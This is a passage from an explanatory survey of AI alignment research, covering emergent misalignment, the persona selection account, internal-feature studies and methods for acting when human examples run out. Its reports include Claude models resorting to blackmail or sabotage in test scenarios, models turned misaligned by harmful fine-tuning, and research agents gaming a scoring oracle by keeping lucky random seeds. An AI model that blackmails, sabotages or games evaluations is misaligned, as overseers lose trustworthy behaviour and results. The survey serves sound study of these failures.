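Other harmful data has similar effects. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four models on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. The models then gave misaligned answers to 17 to 35 percent of unrelated questions. After training on good answers in the same fields, they did so at most 0.42 percent of the time.

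For a developer, this is the opposite of the case where the robot learned the wrong rule because every trip fit two goals. A careless programmer and a malicious one may write identical insecure code, and a model trained on it may generalize as if the motive were malice.

### Selecting a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers one explanation for both the good and the bad cases. It proposes that a language model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, because predicting text requires predicting what different people would write. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the assistant. Each training example makes the model more likely to imitate the sort of character who would give that response to that prompt.

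As a simplified formula, this is:

P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(responses | prompts, character)

Suppose a model initially assigns a careful assistant 10,000 times the probability of a malicious one, and the malicious one would be 10 times as likely to answer an ordinary request with insecure code. Four independent examples of such answers would make the two equally probable, and eight would make the malicious one 10,000 times as probable. If the user asks for insecure code to teach a course, both would write it, so those examples would not be evidence for either one.

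This would explain how a few examples can have such wide effects, since they only have to identify the character, whose other traits come from pretraining. It would also explain why training on advice to users could change what Claude does in a honeypot, since someone who gives thoughtful advice about other people's dilemmas is likely to behave well in their own. Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, though. Even after 6,000 examples of insecure code, Betley and colleagues' model still gave aligned answers most of the time.

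Anthropic's experiments provide some support for this account. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a sabotage scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude, as if part of its safety training applied only to a character named Claude. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Together with ordinary chat training, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The improvement lasted through further reinforcement learning.

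But the trained models did not adopt the character completely. They answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe.

### Evidence from inside the models

If training selects an existing character, some trace of that character should be present in the model beforehand. Nadaf looked for one in a model with 14 billion parameters. The model processed the same responses twice, once after an introduction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious, so any difference in its internal activity on those responses reflected who was supposed to be speaking. These differences lay in similar directions across four unrelated topics.

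Removing these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on harmful data reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding them to a model that had not trained on harmful data made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned. Nadaf also found that spreading a fixed amount of harmful data across four subjects caused more misalignment than drawing it all from one. Varied data may therefore help bad values generalize, as it does good ones.

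These results don't settle the question. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the harmful behavior it was being trained on, so the intervention may have blocked much more than the choice of character. The model had already been through instruction training, so it's unclear whether the directions came from pretraining. The model's answers also didn't show the contrast between insecure code and the same code presented as teaching material. It gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time after training on the insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 percent after training on the educational version.

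Vetter and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that often match recognizable concepts. One feature that became more active after harmful training was associated with attempts to make an assistant act "evil." Strengthening it in a well-behaved model made 62 percent of the model's answers misaligned, a higher rate than any of the harmful datasets had produced. In some misaligned models, weakening a single feature reduced the rate of misaligned answers to about 1 percent.

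The researchers then searched a million web documents for those that activated such features most strongly. Many were stories about villains and domination, as the character account would predict. However, fine-tuning on these human-written documents mostly made the models incoherent rather than coherently misaligned, even when the researchers reformatted the documents as responses to prompts. Fine-tuning on conversations that a language model wrote from the same material did produce coherent misalignment, with up to 10.4 percent of answers misaligned, compared with 4.0 percent for conversations based on random documents in the same setup.

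Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the assistant's role instead of creating a new one, and that machine-written conversations do this efficiently. They could not separate the effect of the conversational format from that of machine-written phrasing. This uncertainty also matters for teaching good values, because examples that work when a language model writes them may not work when people do.

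### Is it really one character?

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that models fine-tuned on harmful data tended to give less harmful answers to prompts that were farther from that data. If the training simply switched a model to an evil character, the change should show up about equally in every kind of conversation. The researchers measured the distance of 822 test prompts from the training data using each model's internal activity before fine-tuning. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure probably overstates how predictable any one answer is, because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer of each model that gave the best correlation.

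Format also made a large difference. Li and colleagues rewrote some of the datasets to present the same content as either advice or code. Misalignment was 52.5 percent lower on average in the less effective format, even though a character who gives harmful medical advice should be just as harmful when writing that advice in a program.

The internal directions linked to misalignment also differed between datasets. One model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 percent of the time. Removing the direction found in that model reduced this to 1.3 percent, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3 percent. Models that had only been told to act evil didn't show a consistent link between distance and harm, which suggests that acting evil on request differs from what fine-tuning produces.

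These results are strong evidence against a single evil character that fine-tuning switches on everywhere. They fit better with a version of the account in which the model has many characters and context determines which one it adopts. Marks and colleagues allow for several, such as a malicious character and a sarcastic one, and Vetter and colleagues found features that led to different kinds of bad behavior. But allowing more characters makes the account less useful for predicting what a model will do in a particular situation, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior it explains.

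*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers another explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. Erosion could account for some loss of good behavior, but it doesn't by itself explain why training on insecure code does more damage than training on secure code or on the same insecure code written for teaching. Both explanations can apply at once. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude resorted to blackmail because its safety training didn't cover such situations, so it acted like the AIs in stories in its training data.

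Li and colleagues tested only harmful data. If good values also fade with distance from the training examples, a model trained on advice to users should behave worse in situations less like those conversations. The honeypots seemed very different from the conversations, yet the model did well in them. The two may be closer in the model's internal activity, which researchers could check by measuring the distance as Li and colleagues did.

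## What can be done when human examples are scarce and the situation is new?

When human examples are scarce and the situation is new, a system can stop, act in a way that is acceptable under every goal that fits the examples, or ask a person. These responses can make a system with few examples more reliable, partly because it then does less on its own. For tasks that nobody can judge, developers have to rely on what the system learned from easier cases. Generalizing this way takes the least human time, but results so far are mixed.

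### Where examples run out

Ordinary recordings contain few emergencies, and staging them is expensive. An operator may steer the delivery robot through thousands of trips without a fire alarm going off. People also give little evidence about some of their values, because everyday situations rarely bring those values into conflict. If the corridors were empty on every recorded trip, the recordings don't show how much delay the operator would accept to avoid startling someone.

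For other tasks, no person can give a good example or reliably recognize one. *Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the relevant skills. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress on this problem in limited settings, but no documented case of a frontier AI lab using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

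### Stopping when the candidates disagree

Trips in the first building can't show what the operator would do in states that never occur there, so Goel and colleagues let a policy stop partway through a trip. Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, needs ordinary demonstrations from the first building and recordings of the same operator in the second, with or without steering commands. For self-driving cars, the first set might come from a sensor-equipped fleet and the second from public dashcam footage.

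1. Keep every policy that matches all of the operator's recorded actions, and choose one of them to drive.
2. Use the recordings from the second building to pick a few of the other policies as *validators*.
3. Keep driving as long as every validator would take the same action as the driving policy, and stop at the first disagreement.

Suppose the policies "go to the dock" and "go to the exit" both fit the trips in the first building, and the learner happens to choose "exit" to drive the robot, with "dock" as a validator. In the first building the two policies always choose the same actions, so the validator never stops the robot. In the second building, trips start in a mailroom that opens onto the middle of a corridor, with the dock at one end and the exit at the other. Both policies drive out of the mailroom but then turn in opposite directions, so the robot stops at the mailroom door,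 just before its wrong turn.

The recordings from the second building all end at the dock, so a learner with a map could infer the goal from them. SeqRejectron does not make this inference because it treats the new dynamics as entirely unknown. It uses the recordings only to identify which disagreements matter on the routes the operator takes.

A few validators are enough. If someone draws nine validators and one challenger at random from the same pool of policies, each of the ten is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the driving policy, so the challenger disagrees before any of the validators on at most one trip in ten. Goel and colleagues extend this argument to a way of drawing validators that works against any challenger, including the operator's true policy.

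They prove that the policy rarely stops in the training environment (*completeness*) and that, in the new one, it does nearly as well as the expert until it stops (*soundness*). If every policy always takes the same action in the same state, the stopping rate and the shortfall from the expert's performance both shrink in proportion to 1/√n, with n recordings of each kind. Halving them therefore takes four times as many recordings, whereas halving the loss from cloning such an expert in an unchanged environment takes only twice as many. With 1,000 candidate policies and typical settings, the bound requires about 39,000 labeled trips to keep the stopping rate in the first building below 5 percent.

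A practical version needed far less data. In 20 trials, a policy learned to land a simulated spacecraft from 30 demonstrations in still air and then had to land in wind. The researchers sampled other policies that fit the demonstrations and chose three as validators because they disagreed strongly with the driving policy on 30 recordings from windy conditions. The driving policy handed control to the expert once its accumulated disagreement with the validators crossed a threshold. With a suitable threshold, it did so rarely in still air but often in wind. However, a developer would have to choose the threshold before seeing such results.

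How far the robot gets before stopping depends on its inductive bias, which determines the rules it considers. If it considers every possible rule, some of those that fit the demonstrations will conflict in any unfamiliar state, so the robot will stop at the first such state it reaches. If it considers too few, the operator's policy may not be among them. Goel and colleagues extend the method to that case, but the guarantee includes an error that grows with the square root of the mismatch between the operator's policy and the best available one. If the two differ on 1 percent of trips, this adds an error on the order of 10 percent.

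### Planning for the worst goal that fits

A robot that can't tell which of several goals is right may still find an action that is acceptable under all of them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to handwritten reward functions. In its example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt to reach a target. She never thinks of lava, so her reward gives it an arbitrary score.

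The method treats Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that she probably wrote something that works well in the places she had in mind:

P(written reward | true weights w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

Here φ̃ lists the average total of each feature, such as grass or lava, when the robot follows the written reward in the training environment, and β is higher for a better designer. The training environment has no lava, so lava's entry in φ̃ is zero and its weight in w doesn't affect the probability. Alice's written reward is therefore equally consistent with every possible lava weight. One version of the method treats the written reward as a set of β demonstrations and runs IRL on them, so the same reasoning applies to recorded trips.

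The robot then samples some of the plausible weights and picks the path with the highest worst-case score. Suppose each step subtracts 1 from the score, the direct path has four steps and crosses one patch of lava, and a detour around the lava has ten steps. If the sampled lava weights are −20, 0 and 20, the worst-case score is −24 for the direct path and −10 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. A robot that used the lava weight of 0 from Alice's reward would drive through the lava.

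The worst case also depends on what counts as zero. Suppose action A is better than action B by 9 points under one reward and worse by 1 point under another. If B is set to zero under both rewards, A's worst score is −1 and the robot chooses B. If A is set to zero instead, B's worst score is −9 and the robot chooses A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points for zero. The average features from training worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between their training and test maps.

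In the simulations, lava covered 5 percent of the test maps, and the cautious robot avoided it much more reliably than a robot that took the written reward literally. This held even when the robot had no lava feature and received only 50 raw measurements for each location. Both robots did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that had to label everything as dirt, grass or target.

In another test, two sensors always agreed in training, but lava in the new environment gave one sensor the same reading as the target and the other the same reading as grass. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors identified. The delivery robot would likewise choose a dock beside an exit if the second building had one. If the dock and the exit are far apart and a trip ends at whichever the robot reaches, each destination has no value under one of the two goals. So if driving carries any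 penalty, the plan with the best worst case is not to move.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, consider every reward that fits the evidence, without assigning probabilities to these rewards. For each option, they find the largest loss that any of these rewards would imply, then choose the option for which this loss is smallest. They call the remaining loss the *uninformativeness* of the evidence, because it measures how much the evidence leaves undetermined for a particular use. A developer can calculate it before deployment, whereas most reward-learning methods pick an arbitrary reward that fits and give no estimate of the possible error.

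In their example, a learner has six pieces of evidence about how much a simulated person values three kinds of objects on a road. It uses them to estimate how much this person prefers one driving policy to another. The true answer is 0.39, but rewards that fit the evidence give values anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The cautious estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward that fits could give an estimate that is wrong by as much as 1.64.

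Caution halves the possible error here, but it can't show which policy the person prefers, because the range includes zero. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that when the remaining loss is too large, the developer has to collect more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee. Their algorithm only compares two policies, so it doesn't plan routes. Both approaches also require the learner's candidate rewards to include the true reward or one close to it.

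### Asking a person, less and less often

The operator can tell the robot which goal is right, which the robot can't learn by stopping or planning for the worst. A developer can collect some answers in advance by choosing where the operator demonstrates. The robot can also ask the operator during use, when it meets a situation nobody planned for.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that never finishes training but asks less over time. Their guarantees don't require the environment to restart after a mistake, as earlier theory did. At each step, the imitator does the following:

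1. It calculates how probable each model of the demonstrator is, given the demonstrator's actions so far.
2. It sets aside the improbable models. A small number α determines how improbable a model has to be.
3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any remaining model gives.
4. It acts with these probabilities. If they add up to less than 1, it uses the remaining probability to let the demonstrator act instead.

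Suppose the robot is in the corridor with two equally probable models of the operator. The "dock" model gives the operator a 0.9 probability of going left, and the "exit" model gives 0.1. The lowest probability either model gives is 0.1 for each direction, so the robot goes left 10 percent of the time, goes right 10 percent of the time, and asks the operator the other 80 percent. With α = 0.01, once the operator has gone left three more times than right, the robot drops the "exit" model and acts without asking.

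Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of asking falls toward zero. They also prove that an event that would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in control stays unlikely with the imitator in control. This matters for catastrophes because the result assumes no limit on how bad an outcome can be. However, the guarantee is numerically weak because the bound on the imitator's risk falls only slowly as the demonstrator's risk falls.

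In one illustration of the method, a travel agent chooses the style of restaurant for three fussy clients. The imitator considered about half a million models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it queried the agent an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Only three eighths of the steps involved a client request, so it queried the agent on about 4 percent of the steps that required a decision.

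The proofs assume that one of the models is exactly right, which Cohen and colleagues call infeasible in many real settings. The developer also has to set α well below the true model's initial probability without knowing that probability. The imitator may discard the right model if α is too high, and it asks for help more often than it needs to if α is too low.

Asking about individual decisions can take less effort than recording whole trips. Judah, Fern and Dietterich (2012), in *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning*, showed that a learner that chooses which states to ask about can need substantially fewer labels than one that only watches. But each question may interrupt someone. Cohen and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Hoque and colleagues that groups its requests. Once it starts asking, it continues until its estimated error is well below the level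 that triggered the first request. People answer more questions in total but are interrupted less often.

### From cases people can judge to cases they can't

Asking doesn't help if the person doesn't know the answer. Developers could instead train a model on problems that people can solve and hope that it also does well on harder ones. Studies of this *easy-to-hard generalization* have had mixed results. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) summarizes two from 2024. Hase and colleagues found that training on easy problems often prepared models for hard ones about as well as training on hard problems did. Sun and colleagues found that fine-tuned models didn't necessarily generalize this way, although reward models could.

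Kordi and colleagues suspected that some of the disagreement came from using human judgments of difficulty, so they estimated each question's difficulty from the results of thousands of language models. They used a method from educational testing in which a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(b−θ)). The resulting difficulties had little relation to school grade, expert ratings or most other human measures.

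Researchers divided each of six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. Training transferred best to neighboring levels and less well as the gap in difficulty grew, and some models did worse than before fine-tuning. Four of the datasets had only about 75 to 130 training questions per level. Training on larger sets might transfer further, but a developer with few examples would also have to use small ones.

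The training method also affects how well a model generalizes. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easy problems improved performance on hard ones for every method except plain supervised fine-tuning. GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm described earlier, did best. Transfer was much worse when the same procedure appeared in a different representation. A model may therefore handle a longer version of a familiar problem but fail on one that looks different.

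*Weak-to-strong generalization* is a related test, in which a weak model plays the part of the human supervisor. Researchers train a stronger model on the weak model's imperfect labels and check whether it does better than its teacher. They measure success by the share of the performance gap it recovers:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student 65 percent, and the same student trained on correct labels 80 percent, the PGR is 0.25.

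*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports the highest performance gap recovered (PGR) so far. The task was to predict which chat response people prefer, using a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. Two people spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

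The agents' best method carried over to mathematics and coding problems, but another carried over only to mathematics. When the researchers tried a third method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they failed to draw out what the larger model knew, since they tried only one simple way of questioning it.

The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and have them scored against the correct answers. They exploited this, for example by trying many random seeds and keeping the ones that happened to score well. Even without such cheating, they could use the scores to learn which ideas worked. Developers working on tasks that nobody can judge would have no such scores, so a PGR of 0.97 does not show that people can supervise systems on those tasks. To show that, the PGR would have to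 come from a method that developers chose on other problems and then applied unchanged.

Supervisors may find it easier to point out a flaw than to give the right answer. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), weak models wrote critiques that stronger models used to revise their work. The critiques, if good enough, improved results on reasoning and alignment benchmarks. A critic only has to suggest a useful direction, which is easier than solving or grading the whole task.

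### The prior as a safety problem

All these kinds of generalization depend on the learner's inductive bias. *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes a 2020 argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in "Better priors as a safety problem." He argued that a neural network trained in the usual way starts from the wrong *prior*, meaning the wrong expectations about the data, and that this threatens safety as well as performance.

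On this view, networks are inefficient and unreliable because their prior gives too little weight to sensible explanations. A better prior would improve both sample efficiency and reliability, with no trade-off between them.

One objection is that the flaw shouldn't put safe systems at a particular disadvantage, because all developers use similar networks. Christiano replied that it may matter more for a system meant to serve people's real interests than for one with a simple, measurable goal, because only the former has to answer questions that nobody can check. A more serious worry is that a network might learn to predict well as a means to some unrelated goal, and stop predicting well once nobody can check its predictions. Christiano was unsure how serious these problems would be in practice.

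The proposed remedy, which Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, explains further, is to have people do the generalizing:

1. Search for background notes, z, that people find plausible and that explain the existing data well.
2. Have people use these notes to label a sample of cases from the new setting.
3. Train a network on those labels and use it only for other cases from the same setting.

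The search looks for the notes with the highest total of

log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the existing examples, x is a situation and y is the correct response to it. For the robot, one set of notes might say that a delivery robot needs to recharge after its trip, and another that it needs to leave the building. Trips in the first building add the same amount to both totals, so the prior decides. If people consider the first explanation 19 times as plausible, it wins by ln 19, or about 2.9, however many trips there are. An ordinary network would leave the question to its inductive bias.

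The model would then learn in the new setting in the ordinary way, instead of having to generalize to it. The notes are hard to find, because to match a large network they might have to contain as much information as the network itself, which is far too much for anyone to read. Christiano suggested using AI systems to help people evaluate longer notes, but then the result depends on whether people can supervise those systems. Training a language model on examples that include reasons, as in the Claude experiments, is a more modest way to supply information that examples without reasons leave out.

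### What each response asks of people

| Response | Human work in advance | Human work in the new setting | Least useful when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at a disagreement | Demonstrations | Recordings of an expert at work, and someone to take over | No expert has worked there, or stopping is dangerous |
| Plan for the worst goal | Demonstrations or a written reward | None | Every useful action is bad under some goal |
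| Ask | Possibly none | Answers on demand, often at first and rarely later | There is no time to ask, or nobody knows the answer |
| Generalize from easier cases | Answers to cases people can judge | None | The new cases are very different |

Stopping works well for the delivery robot in a new building, where an operator can walk the route first and take over if necessary. It works less well in a fire, because there may be no recordings of an expert handling one. Asking people makes sense when they have given little evidence about a value but could easily give more. If a task is beyond human judgment, there is no expert to record or ask, so the remaining options are to generalize from easier cases or not to use the system.

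A cautious system may be safe only because it does very little. A robot that stops at 1 percent of its decisions would finish only about 37 percent of trips of 100 decisions. Goel and colleagues note that a policy that always stops is sound "but useless." Their main guarantee limits how often the policy stops in the training environment, and they can extend it to a new environment only if the two aren't too different. A company that sends someone to rescue the robot several times a day may well raise the robot's threshold for stopping and lose the protection.

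Doing nothing can also be harmful. Goel and colleagues' basic measure of soundness counts penalties only until the policy stops, so a robot that stops in a fire door and blocks it would still look safe. They also analyze a version that counts penalties over the whole trip, but it assumes that the expert takes over immediately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' worst-case planner has a different weakness, since it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. They expect that follow-up questions to the designer would fix this, but those would take more human time.

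Developers can also try to measure how cautious an agent needs to be. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines methods for making agents conservative with conformal techniques, which set a threshold from cases with known outcomes to keep errors below a chosen rate. These techniques normally assume that the known cases resemble the ones the system will face, so a threshold set on ordinary trips might be wrong during a fire.
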